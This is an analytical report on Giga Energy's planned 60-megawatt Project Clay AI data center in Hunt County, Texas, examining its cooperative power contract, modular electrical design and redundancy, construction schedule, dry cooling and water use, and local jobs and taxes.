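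Developers and some utilities argue that a large customer can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, since poles and substations cost about the same however much power flows through them. Project Clay would use about two and a half times as much electricity per megawatt of peak demand as homes do, so its bills could cover a lot of equipment relative to the peak demand it adds. Rob Hochstetler, Central's chief executive, told Who's On The Move that data centers can pay for system costs that would otherwise fall on members.

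This argument depends on the contract. In RFD-TV's *AI Data Center Boom Raises Power Supply Questions for Rural America*, the head of NRECA says data centers could benefit both sides if cooperatives negotiate well, but that "the devil is always in the details". CoServ, a North Texas cooperative, promises its members in *Data Centers* that any data center will pay the cost of serving it. Lane, who runs Trinity Valley, a Rayburn member cooperative, is more cautious, telling members in *Data Center Growth Will Bring Challenges and Opportunities* that there are "plenty of unknowns" in how the boom will affect them.

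Opponents of data centers doubt that such promises will hold. Foxhall (2026), in *An unprecedented data center boom means new challenges for Texas*, counted at least 248 planned projects in the state and reported fears that they would raise bills and make the grid less reliable. Even if each utility makes its own data center pay for the nearest substation, the data centers can together drive up shared costs. State officials acknowledge this risk. In July, after Abbott ordered regulators to protect households, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (2026) said that residential customers would not "foot the bill" for the industry's growth.

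The greatest risk to a small cooperative may be losing a large customer. CoBank, a lender to rural businesses, says that cooperatives expanded to serve large industrial customers in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, and that the remaining members faced higher rates when some of those customers closed or moved abroad. Project Clay's lease runs for ten years, much less than the life of a substation, and its tenant could fail sooner.

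An upfront payment from Giga would protect members from being left with the cost of the feeders, but not from losses on a power contract that Rayburn or Farmers had signed for the site. For example, if the data center closed and the cooperatives had to resell 526,000 megawatt-hours a year at a loss of $10 each, they would lose about $5.3 million a year. If Farmers bore the whole loss, that would be roughly $105 a year for each of its 50,000 homes and businesses. If market prices had risen in the meantime, the cooperatives would make a profit instead.

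The usual remedy is a minimum bill. Idaho National Laboratory's *Power System Implications of Operating Large Loads* (2025) found that many states require large customers to pay for 60 to 85 percent of the demand they contract for, even if they use less. For a 60-megawatt contract, that would be 36 to 51 megawatts. The White House's voluntary *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* goes further, asking companies to pay for the power and equipment brought online for them whether or not they use it. Giga's page for residents doesn't mention the pledge.

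The city-owned utility in Denton, also in North Texas, put this protection in its contract with Core Scientific. The company must pay all its power and transmission costs plus a base charge, a utility official told Community Impact's *Denton* (2026). Farmers could ask the same of Giga, but it would also need a deposit or a guarantee, because it could collect little of a minimum bill from a bankrupt company.

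## A factory-built data center and its eight-month schedule

Once Farmers' power reaches the edge of Project Clay, Giga's GigaBase modules have to lower the voltage, provide backup power and deliver electricity to the racks. Giga says building these modules in factories will let it finish the site in less than eight months. Giga has not published the design of Project Clay, so the ratings below come from its general product pages, and the module counts are only illustrative.

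### From the switchgear to the racks

Giga Energy's *GigaBase* lists the modules and their ratings. Power first enters the medium-voltage switchgear, a bank of heavy circuit breakers. Each switchgear module has two incoming feeders from the utility and ten outgoing circuits. If one circuit has a fault, its breaker opens and the other nine keep working.

Each circuit leads to a power skid, a steel frame that holds a transformer rated at 3.6 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and a switchboard rated at 5,000 amperes. For computers, 3.6 MVA is nearly the same as 3.6 megawatts. If both ratings describe the same full load, the skid delivers power at about 415 volts, a common voltage for server racks. At 24,900 volts, the same power requires a current of only about 83 amperes.

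Two modules provide backup power. The "UPS E-House" (uninterruptible power supply) holds lithium-ion batteries that can deliver 3.0 megawatts. The diesel generator module delivers 3.3 megawatts and can run for 24 hours without refueling. Prefabricated conductors join all these units.

The power goes to the GigaPod, a 45-foot module that holds the racks. According to *GigaPod* (Sandhu, 2026), an overhead busway, a long enclosed conductor, runs the length of the pod with a cable down to each rack, and pipes under the floor supply cooling water. The pod also comes in lengths of 90 and 135 feet, and Giga says it can hold chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google or Cerebras.

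Giga gives three different capacities for the pod. Sandhu's article puts it at 1.7 megawatts in one paragraph and 1.4 in another, while Giga Energy's *Rack-ready AI compute pod* gives a maximum of 1.9. A site with 60 megawatts of IT load would need 43 pods at the lowest figure and 32 at the highest. The capacity may depend on which racks the customer chooses, but Giga doesn't explain the difference.

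### When grid power fails

The batteries and generators work as a relay. Giga has not published the timing, but a typical sequence looks like this:

| Time after the failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| First few milliseconds | The batteries take over. Each server's own power supply stores enough energy to cover any brief dip. |
| 1 to 5 seconds | The control system waits in case the grid recovers, as it often does, and then starts the generators. |
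| 10 to 15 seconds | The engines reach full speed. Breakers disconnect the utility and connect the generators. |
| 15 to 60 seconds | The load moves from the batteries to the generators in steps, and the chillers restart. |
| Up to 24 hours | The generators run on the fuel in their tanks. After that, trucks have to refill them. |
| Several minutes after the grid returns | The control system moves the load back to the grid, and the batteries recharge. |

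The pumps and fans inside the pods also need battery power, because tightly packed chips can overheat very quickly if the water stops moving.

A battery's megawatt rating measures how much power it can deliver, but not for how long, and Giga does not say how many minutes its batteries would last. If a generator failed to start, the tenant would have only until the batteries ran out to save its work. A company training a model would otherwise lose all progress since its last saved copy.

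### How three units can cover for a fourth

Some equipment will eventually fail, so a data center needs spares. In an arrangement Giga calls 4N/3, four separate "power trains" supply each group of computers, and any three can carry the full load. In this example, each train has one power skid, one battery unit and one generator.

The 3.0-megawatt battery unit has the lowest rating in each train, so it sets the train's limit. Four trains can support 9 megawatts of computers even if one fails. Each normally carries 2.25 megawatts, and if one fails, the other three each carry their limit of 3.0.

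For this to work, each rack must connect to two trains. Four trains, A to D, form six possible pairs, and each pair supplies 1.5 megawatts of racks. If train A fails, the racks on pairs AB, AC and AD draw all their power from B, C and D, so the extra load spreads evenly and no computer shuts down.

At 9 megawatts per group, the site's 60-megawatt IT load would need seven groups, or 28 trains. The usual alternative, known as 2N, is to install two complete sets of equipment.

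| Arrangement for 60 MW of IT load | Trains | Installed capacity | Capacity beyond 60 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spares | 20 | 60 MW | None |
| 4N/3 | 28 | 84 MW | 24 MW |
| Full duplication | 40 | 120 MW | 60 MW |

With 4N/3, Giga would avoid buying 12 transformer skids, 12 battery units and 12 generators, but each group can lose only one train. If two fail together, the 1.5 megawatts of racks that depend on that pair shut down at once. The remaining 7.5 megawatts of racks would overload the other two trains, which can supply only 6 megawatts, unless the tenant cut its use immediately. A group also has no spare while Giga is servicing one of its trains. Failures in different groups do much less harm, because each group has its own spare.

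Giga rates one of its standard blocks at 8.4 megawatts of IT load, slightly less than 9, perhaps because the batteries also have to run pumps and fans. This rating doesn't show whether Project Clay's 60 megawatts is IT load or facility power. Seven blocks would have 58.8 megawatts of IT load. Each block's three generators supply 9.9 megawatts, and if that is enough to run the whole block and its cooling, six blocks would draw up to 59.4 megawatts of facility power. Giga could have rounded either total to 60.

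### How factory work saves time

Builders of conventional data centers do much of the work in sequence, so a delay at one step holds up the next. *Shovel-ready to rack-ready in 9 months* (Sandhu, 2026) says that transformers, switchboards and chillers often take more than 50 weeks to arrive from established manufacturers. Giga's Houston factory has a stated capacity of 1,000 transformers a year, so it would take about ten days to make the 28 in this example.

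Giga saves time mainly by preparing the site and making the modules at the same time. Its standard plan allows two months for design, starting in month 0. From month 1 to month 6, crews prepare the ground and put up the building while the factories make and test the modules. The modules go onto the site between months 6 and 9. If the factories started only after the building was up, the same plan would take about 14 months, the low end of the 14 to 18 months that Giga attributes to its competitors. That comparison is somewhat generous to Giga, because experienced developers also order equipment long before they need it.

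Moving the testing indoors also helps, because rain can't stop work in a factory and staff there can replace a faulty part without holding up electricians and pipe fitters on the site. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) reports that construction executives are short of both trades.

Sandhu claims GigaBase cuts on-site labor by up to 90 percent. He says a conventional 40-megawatt project needs 400 to 500 electricians. At that rate, a 60-megawatt project would need 600 to 750. In Hunt County, Giga Energy has promised residents that no more than 100 workers will be on site at once. It can probably keep that promise and its schedule only if most of the work happens in the factories.

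Vincent (2026), in *Beyond Modular*, names Siemens, Vertiv and Fluidstack among the other companies moving work from the construction site to the factory, though Sandhu writes that Giga has no competition in site development.

### What a factory cannot speed up

Farmers and its suppliers have to provide the feeders and any new substation equipment, and Giga can't energize the site until they finish. Public agencies have to issue the permits. The tenant also needs fiber-optic links to outside networks, and a network company may have to dig along miles of road to install them.

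These delays can last years. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) expect a New Mexico campus for Oracle to open in 2029 instead of 2027 because the new gas pipeline it needs ran into permit problems. Project Clay's risks are milder because it is much smaller and needs no pipeline, but faster manufacturing would not shorten this kind of delay.

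Commissioning, the final testing of the whole site, also has to happen in place, because a generator that works in the factory may still fail to share a load with the others. Crews normally connect large heaters that draw as much power as the computers will, then cut the utility supply to see how the site responds. They have many combinations to test at a site with 28 trains.

Giga also depends on suppliers. It says it makes everything from power modules to chillers, but it almost certainly buys the diesel engines and battery cells that go into them. One late shipment of engines could delay a site even if every transformer were ready.

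### How modular is Project Clay?

Giga tells Hunt County residents to expect a "pre-engineered metal building" with electrical and cooling equipment, and it describes GigaPods as units that drop into a data center hall. The modular pods at Project Clay will therefore probably stand indoors, unlike the outdoor containers at Giga's Bitcoin mines.

The building should have plenty of room for the pods. Giga doesn't publish their width, but if each is 15 feet wide, 36 pods would cover about 24,000 square feet, or about a quarter of the 100,000 square feet in the state filing. The rest could hold corridors, electrical rooms, offices or conventionally built computer halls.

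Project Clay is therefore probably partly factory-built and partly built on site. The power and cooling equipment comes from factories. So does the steel frame of a pre-engineered building, which arrives cut and drilled for crews to bolt together. But Giga Energy's *Data center construction for AI deployment* lists grading, a concrete slab and a substation connection among the work done on site, and a pod can't go indoors until the building has a floor.

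In this example, after the factories finish, Giga would still have to place and connect 84 skids, battery units and generators, along with about 36 pods, not counting any chillers. Over the three months in its standard plan, that is more than one large module a day.

### Five versions of the schedule

Giga and the state filing give several lengths and dates, which measure slightly different things.

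| Source | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giga's standard plan | Design begins | Site is ready for racks | 9 months |
| Lease announcement, construction | July 2026 | By March 2027 | Less than 8 months |
| State filing for BT Gateway | 1 August 2026 | 12 February 2027 | 195 days, or about 6.4 months |
| Lease announcement, ready for service | July 2026 | Spring 2027 | About 8 to 12 months |
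| Giga's page for residents | July 2026 | By mid-2027 | Up to 12 months |

The "less than eight months" that Bacudo reports is roughly Giga's usual nine-month plan, counted from a later starting point. Giga's nine months include a month of design before any work on the ground. Project Clay's schedule is counted from the start of grading in July, which would be month 1, so month 9 falls in March 2027.

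All five versions could be true. Crews might finish the building in February and the equipment in March, then spend the spring testing it. But Giga could also open the site in late June, more than four months after the date in the filing, and still meet the date it gave residents. Four months' rent is about $33 million.

Giga's record doesn't show whether the plan is realistic. Sandhu introduced GigaBase in July 2026, the same month work began in Hunt County, so the nine-month claim can't have been based on a finished GigaBase site. He also says Giga once built a 40-megawatt site in 60 days, but he doesn't name it or say what it contained. It may well have been a Bitcoin mine, which would have been much simpler to build.

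### How long other AI data centers took

The closest comparison is a data center in New Jersey that the developer DataOne built for Nebius, another AI cloud provider. The 50-megawatt first phase relied heavily on prefabricated parts, and DataOne had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025, DataOne planned to deliver the phase in four months. The work took 10 or 11 months, according to a reconstruction by Knuhtsen and colleagues based on company statements and satellite images.

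Late suppliers caused two months of the delay. After that, the shell went up very quickly, but the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer. In September an executive said delivery of the whole building was imminent, yet in mid-December crews were still installing chillers for the second half. Knuhtsen and colleagues nonetheless consider 10 or 11 months very fast for the industry.

Core Scientific's campus in Denton, also in North Texas, took longer. The company was converting Bitcoin mining buildings there for CoreWeave, and its entry with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation scheduled the work from 1 November 2024 to 29 December 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks large data centers through satellite images and company statements. Its *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) shows 67 megawatts running at the end of December 2025, about a quarter of the 262 megawatts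 the site reached the following July.

Weather caused part of the trouble at Denton. The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) relays a report that summer rain and wind kept contractors from pouring concrete and delayed the project by about 60 days. Knuhtsen and colleagues also cite permit problems and a redesign for new Nvidia equipment, and they suspect that a transformer exploded. Building in factories would protect Giga from some of these problems, but Hunt County has much the same weather as Denton, and Giga still has to pour a slab.

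Much faster construction is possible. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) report that Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in 122 days, though inside an existing factory building. *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* (Bisnow) reports that xAI's next site, Colossus 2, reached 200 megawatts in about six months, while comparable projects for other companies took around 15 months. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), xAI powered that site quickly by installing gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Giga can't do the same under its current plan because its generators are only for backup.

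| Site | Capacity | Planned time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | First 200 MW | Not given | About 6 months |
| DataOne, New Jersey | First 50 MW | 4 months | 10 to 11 months |
| Core Scientific, Denton | First 67 MW | Not given | 14 months |
| Core Scientific, Denton | 262 MW | 14 months | 20 months |
| Project Clay | 60 MW | Less than 8 months | Under construction |

Broader surveys also suggest caution. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that timelines for the sites Epoch AI tracks range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, but most of these sites are far larger than Project Clay. SynMax, which sells forecasts based on satellite images, checked 168 projects totaling 11 gigawatts that were due by June 2026. Its *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* found that only 5.5 gigawatts arrived on time. SynMax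 considered the promised dates for 12 of the projects physically impossible to meet, and 11 of those projects were late. The one that met its date was a 30-megawatt site, so small projects may have a better chance of beating the usual timetable.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that many alarming statistics about delays count speculative projects that have no equipment on order. Project Clay is less risky than those because it has a tenant and began construction in July. But Knuhtsen and colleagues also warn about new developers with real projects and optimistic schedules. Giga fits that description well, since it has never announced the opening of an AI site this large.

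Project Clay would open in May or June 2027 if it took as long as DataOne's first phase, and in September at the pace of Denton's first 67 megawatts. It seems most likely to open between those dates. Finishing by March would be exceptionally fast for a new building, though Giga's control over its transformers and the site's small size make it possible.

### Progress since the November announcement

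There has been little construction news since Giga announced the lease. Zabalist's *BT Gateway Data Center in ROYSE CITY, TX*, a page that republishes state filings, shows that the accessibility review of the plans ended in September and that the scheduled dates have not changed, but neither fact shows how much has been built. EconoTimes ran a picture of earthmoving equipment in Royse City with its story, but credited it to TokenPost.ai, so it may not be a photograph of the site.

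As of 5 December, nobody appears to have reported a finished roof, a module delivery or a power connection. Under Giga's standard plan, the building should be nearly complete by now and the first modules should be arriving.

A dated satellite image of the roof would help check the schedule. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time for interior work, racks and networking. By that rule, opening on 1 March would require a finished roof by early October, and opening at the end of June would require one by the end of January. Factory-made modules should shorten the gap, so a roof still missing in December would not rule out a spring opening. If it were still missing in February, even a mid-2027 opening would be doubtful.

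## Cooling and water use

Nearly all the electricity that reaches Project Clay's computers turns into heat, which Giga says it will remove without using local water. If Giga's 60 megawatts is IT load, the cooling system has to remove about 60 megawatts of heat day and night. If it is power for the whole facility, the computers give off only about 46 megawatts, and the water and cooling power estimates below fall by roughly a quarter.

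### From the chip to the outside air

Fans alone used to be enough to cool a data center. Racks traditionally drew 5 to 15 kilowatts, but a rack of Nvidia's current GB300 chips draws 165, according to *A guide to AI data center cooling equipment*, which O'Neal (2026) wrote for Giga. Removing 165 kilowatts of heat from one cabinet would take about 12 cubic meters of air per second if the air warms by 11°C. It would take less than 4 liters of water per second for the same temperature rise. O'Neal considers liquid piped directly to the chips the only reliable method above 50 kilowatts per rack.

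In a server of this kind, a metal cold plate sits on each GPU. Coolant flows through channels in the plate that are thinner than a human hair, picks up heat and runs to a cooling distribution unit. There, a heat exchanger transfers the heat to a second, larger loop, and the coolant returns to the servers. The exchanger keeps the two liquids separate because dirt from the larger loop could clog the plates.

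About 20 percent of the heat comes from parts without cold plates, such as memory and power supplies. Fans blow air over these parts, and "fan walls" then cool the air with water. Sandhu says the fan walls and the two distribution units in Giga's pods use the same outer loop.

That loop runs outdoors to the chillers. According to *Giga's Modular Chiller* (O'Neal, 2026), Giga's 2-megawatt unit removes 1.9 megawatts of heat when the outdoor air is 35°C (95°F), cooling the returning liquid from 33°C to 22°C. Sixty megawatts would take at least 32 of these units, not counting spares. Chillers lose capacity as the air gets hotter, and summer afternoons in North Texas often pass 35°C, so Giga probably needs a few more.

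Each chiller has two modes, neither of which evaporates water. In dry mode, fans pull outdoor air across a coil of warm liquid, which cools the liquid only when the air is cooler than it is. In mechanical mode, a compressor squeezes a refrigerant until it is hotter than the outdoor air, so the refrigerant can release heat even on a very hot afternoon.

Dry mode uses much less electricity, but how often it can cool the loop without compressors depends on the loop's temperature. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) applies a rule of thumb that a dry cooler can bring water to within about 5°C of the outdoor air. By that rule, Giga would need outdoor air at 17°C (63°F) or below to supply liquid at 22°C without compressors. The Dallas area averages about 19°C over the year. Between 17°C and 33°C, outdoor air could provide part of the cooling. O'Neal writes that dry coolers handle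 the loop's cooling at GigaBase sites for most hours of the year. In Hunt County, with a 22°C loop, this is probably true only if it includes hours when the compressors are also running.

A warmer loop would allow more dry cooling. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips can be cooled with water at up to 45°C. A dry cooler can supply water at that temperature even when the outdoor air is 40°C. But 45°C water is too warm to cool the air for the memory and power supplies, and Giga's fan walls share the loop. This may be why Giga rates its chiller at 22°C.

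Warmer chips also draw more power, because more current leaks through them. When Zhang and colleagues simulated a site in Hong Kong with evaporative cooling, the servers and cooling together used the least energy at 31°C. Above that, the servers' extra energy use exceeded the energy saved on cooling.

### Cooling the same site by evaporation

Many large data centers use cooling towers instead. A tower sprays warm water into moving air, and the part that evaporates takes heat with it. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.45 megajoules. Sixty megawatts is 60 megajoules a second, so the site would need:

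60 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 24.5 kilograms of water per second

Cooling the computers would evaporate about 560,000 US gallons of water a day, or 204 million gallons a year. This assumes that the computers always run at full power, that evaporation removes all their heat and that no compressors add heat.

Real sites may need less or more water than this. In cool weather, some of the heat warms the air instead of evaporating water. But operators also have to drain some water from the towers before minerals build up, which increases the supply they need. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers evaporate about 75 percent of the water they take in, so a site that evaporated 560,000 gallons a day would need a supply of about 750,000.

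Many operators also use dry cooling for much of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather. This lowers their yearly water use but does little for the local utility, which has to size its pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day. Han and colleagues found that a data center's peak daily water use is often six times its average.

Engineers compare sites by water usage effectiveness (WUE), the liters of water a site uses for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. The simple calculation above gives a WUE of 1.47. Zhang and colleagues simulated evaporative systems across 19 climate zones and got values from 0.38 to 2.63, with a median of 1.21. At the median, a site with 60 megawatts of IT load would evaporate about 169 million gallons a year.

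### Is "two homes" believable?

Giga Energy tells Hunt County residents that the whole campus will use about as much water as two households, mostly for handwashing and coffee. Masanet puts average indoor use at 138 gallons per home per day, so two homes would use 276 gallons a day, or about 100,000 gallons a year. Giga doesn't say whether its comparison includes outdoor use, which could roughly double the figure.

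The claim is reasonable for the staff alone. If 24 employees each work five days a week, about 17 are on site on an average day, and 276 gallons a day is about 16 gallons per person, which is about what an office worker uses. Visiting contractors and the tenant's technicians would add to the total, but twice as many people would still use only about as much water as four homes.

Whether the cooling claim holds depends on the outdoor equipment, because "closed loop" often describes only the indoor pipes. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives the example of Meta's Indiana campus, which has closed-loop liquid cooling but still needs up to 8 million gallons of water a day at full size to reject its heat. Giga's published chiller design has no water spray, so if Project Clay uses that chiller, it should need almost no water for daily cooling.

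The loop still has to be filled before it can work. Masanet cites a rule of 3 to 10 gallons for each ton of cooling capacity, and removing a megawatt of heat takes 284 tons. With 20 percent spare capacity, Project Clay's outer loop would hold roughly 60,000 to 200,000 gallons. Giga Energy says it trucks the coolant in from the factory and takes none of the first fill from local supplies, so the water would come from another community's supply. Delivery would take between a dozen and three dozen tanker loads, which is practical.

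Giga rates its chiller using a mixture that is 25 percent propylene glycol, a fairly low-toxicity antifreeze. At that concentration, the outer loop would hold 15,000 to 50,000 gallons of glycol. The coolant in the servers' loop also contains chemicals that prevent corrosion. Giga says it doesn't send contaminated wastewater into municipal systems, so it would presumably have to truck away old coolant.

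Sealed loops lose very little water, but their coolant eventually has to be replaced. Oracle (2026) expects to add no more than 1,000 gallons a year at Project Jupiter, a much larger campus that needs about 2.5 million gallons to fill each building. *Hut 8 Expands Texas AI Data Center*, a local radio station's article, reports that Hut 8 plans to keep the water at Beacon Point for four to seven years. If Giga followed that schedule, it would replace its coolant once or twice during the ten-year lease. Even if all the coolant, including the first fill, came from Hunt County, it would average at most about 61,000 gallons a year, a little more than one home uses.

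Humidifiers could make a bigger difference. Very dry air lets static electricity build up, and Masanet notes that even liquid-cooled computer halls often need added moisture. Han and colleagues write that a large data center can use millions of gallons of water a year for this. One million gallons would equal the yearly indoor use of 20 homes. Hunt County's air is fairly humid and the pods are small, so Project Clay may need little or no added moisture, but Giga hasn't addressed this. It also hasn't said whether the two-home figure covers watering the landscape screen or testing the fire system.

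All the published figures for Project Clay's water use come from Giga, and they cannot be checked against meter readings until the site opens. The size of the water connection would be a good early check, since a supplier would not normally install a large main to serve only 24 employees. Once the site is open, a year of water bills would show how much it uses.

### The price in electricity

Compressors use more power than cooling towers, and they use the most in hot weather, when Texans are also running their air conditioners. If Giga's chillers remove four units of heat for each unit of electricity on a 35°C afternoon, a typical rate for air-cooled machines, they would draw 15 megawatts to remove 60 megawatts of heat.

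*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* reports that evaporation commonly cuts peak cooling power in summer by 25 to 35 percent. For Project Clay, that would be about 4 to 5 megawatts, the peak demand of 1,000 to 1,300 Texas homes. Han and colleagues apply the same percentages to a data center's total electricity use. That can't be right for Project Clay, because a quarter of its total would be about 19 megawatts, more than the chillers draw.

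The annual difference is harder to estimate. Han and colleagues compare two Nevada data centers that belong to the same company. The one that relies mainly on dry cooling had an annual PUE 6.4 to 10.2 percent higher than the one that relies heavily on evaporation. For a site with 60 megawatts of IT load and a baseline PUE of 1.09, an increase of that size would add 37,000 to 58,000 megawatt-hours a year, or $1.8 million to $2.9 million at $50 per megawatt-hour. Evaporation works especially well in Nevada's dry air, so the gap in Hunt County should be smaller.

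Company-wide averages show a less consistent pattern. Han and colleagues compiled the 2024 figures in the first four rows below, mostly from company reports, and did not name the companies. The last two rows are medians from simulations by Zhang and colleagues. The final columns show the results of applying each pair of figures to 60 megawatts of IT load.

| | PUE | WUE | Electricity per year | Water per year |
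|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler with high water use | 1.09 | 1.13 | 573,000 MWh | 157 million gallons |
| Hyperscaler with low water use | 1.08 | 0.14 | 568,000 MWh | 19 million gallons |
| Colocation company with high water use | 1.23 | 1.28 | 646,000 MWh | 178 million gallons |
| Colocation company with low water use | 1.33 | 0.06 | 699,000 MWh | 8 million gallons |
| Simulated liquid cooling, evaporative | 1.083 | 1.21 | 569,000 MWh | 169 million gallons |
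| Simulated liquid cooling, dry | 1.075 | 0 | 565,000 MWh | None |

The two colocation companies show the expected trade-off between water and electricity, but the two hyperscalers don't. The second hyperscaler used about an eighth as much water per unit of computing as the first, with almost the same PUE. These averages mix many climates and building designs, so they can't isolate the effect of cooling, but they do show that a company can save a lot of water without wasting electricity.

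In the simulations, dry cooling had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in about three-quarters of the cases, partly because the spray pumps in an evaporative system run all the time. But those cases include cold climates and loops as warm as 50°C. Evaporative cooling has the lower PUE when the weather is hot and the loop is cool, as it is for Giga's chiller in a Texas summer.

Hybrid systems can avoid much of the trade-off between saving water and saving electricity. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* describes a two-year trial at NREL, a US national laboratory, in which a hybrid cooler cut WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 with no loss of energy efficiency. Giga has chosen to use no water for cooling, which requires more electricity on the hottest days but avoids the need to negotiate for a large water supply.

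### Water at the power plants

Project Clay will also use water indirectly, through the power plants that supply its electricity. Coal and nuclear plants, and many gas plants, drive turbines with steam and then cool it, usually by evaporating water. Wind and solar farms use almost no water. Excluding hydropower, the water use rates Masanet collects for different plants range from zero to just under 5 liters per kilowatt-hour (about 1,300 gallons per megawatt-hour).

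A reasonable estimate of water use by Texas power plants is 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, based on typical rates rather than a measured state average. It assumes that gas plants supply a little under half the state's power and use about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, and that coal and nuclear plants together supply about a fifth and use about 650. The result is slightly above 200, rounded down because some gas plants need little or no cooling water.

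The next table compares two versions of a site with 60 megawatts of IT load. The evaporative version has a PUE of 1.09 and the median WUE of 1.21. The air-cooled version uses 8 percent more electricity, an increase near the middle of the Nevada range.

| Per year | Evaporative cooling | Air-cooled chillers |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 573,000 MWh | 619,000 MWh |
| Water used on site | 169 million gallons | 0.1 million gallons |
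| Water used at power plants | 115 million gallons | 124 million gallons |
| Total water | 283 million gallons | 124 million gallons |

Giga's design therefore saves about 18 gallons on site for every extra gallon that power plants use. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) reports a similar result from a model of Michigan's grid, in which air cooling nearly halved total water use but raised use at power plants by about a third. If Project Clay's power-plant water use also rose by a third, its total would still be 46 percent lower than with evaporative cooling.

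### Which water should Hunt County count?

There is a good case for counting only local water, because a town can get electricity from across the state but usually can't replace its water supply that way. Han and colleagues cite a 2006 federal survey in which water systems serving 3,301 to 10,000 people had average spare treatment capacity of 0.68 million gallons a day. They estimate that evaporative cooling for 60 megawatts of IT load would need 0.3 to 1.5 million gallons on its peak day, and more in a hot climate, so one such customer could use all of a small system's spare capacity. Power plants mostly use water that isn't fit to drink, so they seldom compete directly with households for water.

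Alston and colleagues argue for counting the water used at power plants as well as at the data center, because that water also comes from a river or aquifer. In their model, water supplies shrank in areas far from the data centers, an effect that a report on the facility alone would leave out. The effect also changed with the season. The water used to generate each extra unit of electricity varied by about 50 percent from month to month, as different plants responded to the added demand.

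The local figure is the right one for a county deciding whether its own wells and pipes can meet the demand, and Giga's is very low. A state planning for drought also needs the larger figure, 124 million gallons a year, which is more than 1,200 times what Giga tells residents the campus will use. Most of that water would evaporate, whereas most household water returns through the sewer.

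## Jobs, taxes and nuisance in Hunt County

Hunt County will probably gain much more from Project Clay in taxes than in wages. A permanent staff of 24 would earn about $3.6 million a year in total, and Giga estimates the yearly tax at twice that, $7.2 million.

### How many jobs?

The 24 permanent jobs work out to 0.4 per megawatt, or one for every $16 million of the $384 million in the state filing. If the tenant also fills the building with $1.5 billion of chips, the total rises to about $79 million per job.

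Many Texas data centers employ more people. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, estimates that companies generally have 50 to 150 or more employees at each one (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The article also reports promises of 60 permanent jobs at one proposed project in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, and 220 at another. It doesn't give either project's power use, so we can't compare jobs per megawatt.

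The coalition also estimates that each data center job supports six others, which would mean 144 more jobs from Project Clay. But those jobs could be anywhere in the economy, and the coalition lobbies for the industry.

Giga's 24 permanent jobs would pay well for the area. Even the lowest-paid employee would earn about as much as a typical household in the site's ZIP code, where the median household income is $118,105, according to a census estimate cited by Zabalist. On its page for residents, Giga promises to seek out local contractors for construction but makes no such promise about the permanent jobs. Royse City is close enough to Dallas that those jobs could go to commuters.

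The 300 construction jobs will last less than three months each on average, because no more than 100 workers will be on site at once during the eight-month build. That is at most 800 worker-months, or the equivalent of 67 people working for a year. Giga's practice of building in factories reduces traffic and crowding in Hunt County, but it also moves much of the paid work to Houston and Long Beach, California.

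### Who would receive the $7.2 million?

Giga Energy tells residents that the $7.2 million is a yearly average "for Hunt County". Giga presented the project to the county's commissioners on 14 July, and Govly's summary of the meeting, *Commissioners Court Regular Session 07/14/2026* (2026), describes the money as county tax revenue. But the county government is one of several bodies that tax the property, and it can't receive the full $7.2 million unless the site is worth far more than the filing suggests.

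Hunt County set its 2025 property tax rate at about 33.3 cents per $100 of value. At that rate, a taxable value of $384 million would bring in $1.28 million a year. To pay the county government $7.2 million a year, the site would need a taxable value of about $2.16 billion.

The next table adds the other likely recipients. The hospital district's rate is the one proposed in Hunt Regional Healthcare's *Posting of Fiscal 2026 Budget*. The school and emergency services rates are assumptions, because no published record confirms which of these districts cover the site. A rate of $1.20 is typical of a fast-growing Texas school district, and 10 cents is the most an emergency services district can charge.

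| Taxing body | Rate per $100 of value | Yearly tax on $384 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt County | $0.333 | $1.28 million |
| Hunt Memorial Hospital District | $0.207 | $0.80 million |
| School district | $1.20 (assumed) | $4.61 million |
| Emergency services district | $0.10 (assumed) | $0.38 million |
| Total | $1.84 | $7.07 million |

The total is so close to Giga's figure that Giga very probably added up all the local taxes. If so, the county government would receive less than a fifth of the money and the schools about two-thirds.

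Homeowners' tax rates are a less reliable check on Giga's figure, which is about 1.9 percent of the filed cost. Ownwell's *Royse City, Hunt County, Texas Property Taxes* (2026) gives a median rate of 1.91 percent for homes in the city. But homeowners get exemptions that a data center doesn't, and they pay city tax, which Project Clay probably won't because the site appears to be outside the city limits.

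### How much of the tax stays local?

Texas's school finance system reduces the local gain. The state sets each district's operating budget mainly by the number and needs of its students. Local property taxes fund that budget first and the state covers the rest, so the state pays less when a district's tax base grows. A district that raises more than its allotted amount must send most of the excess to the state.

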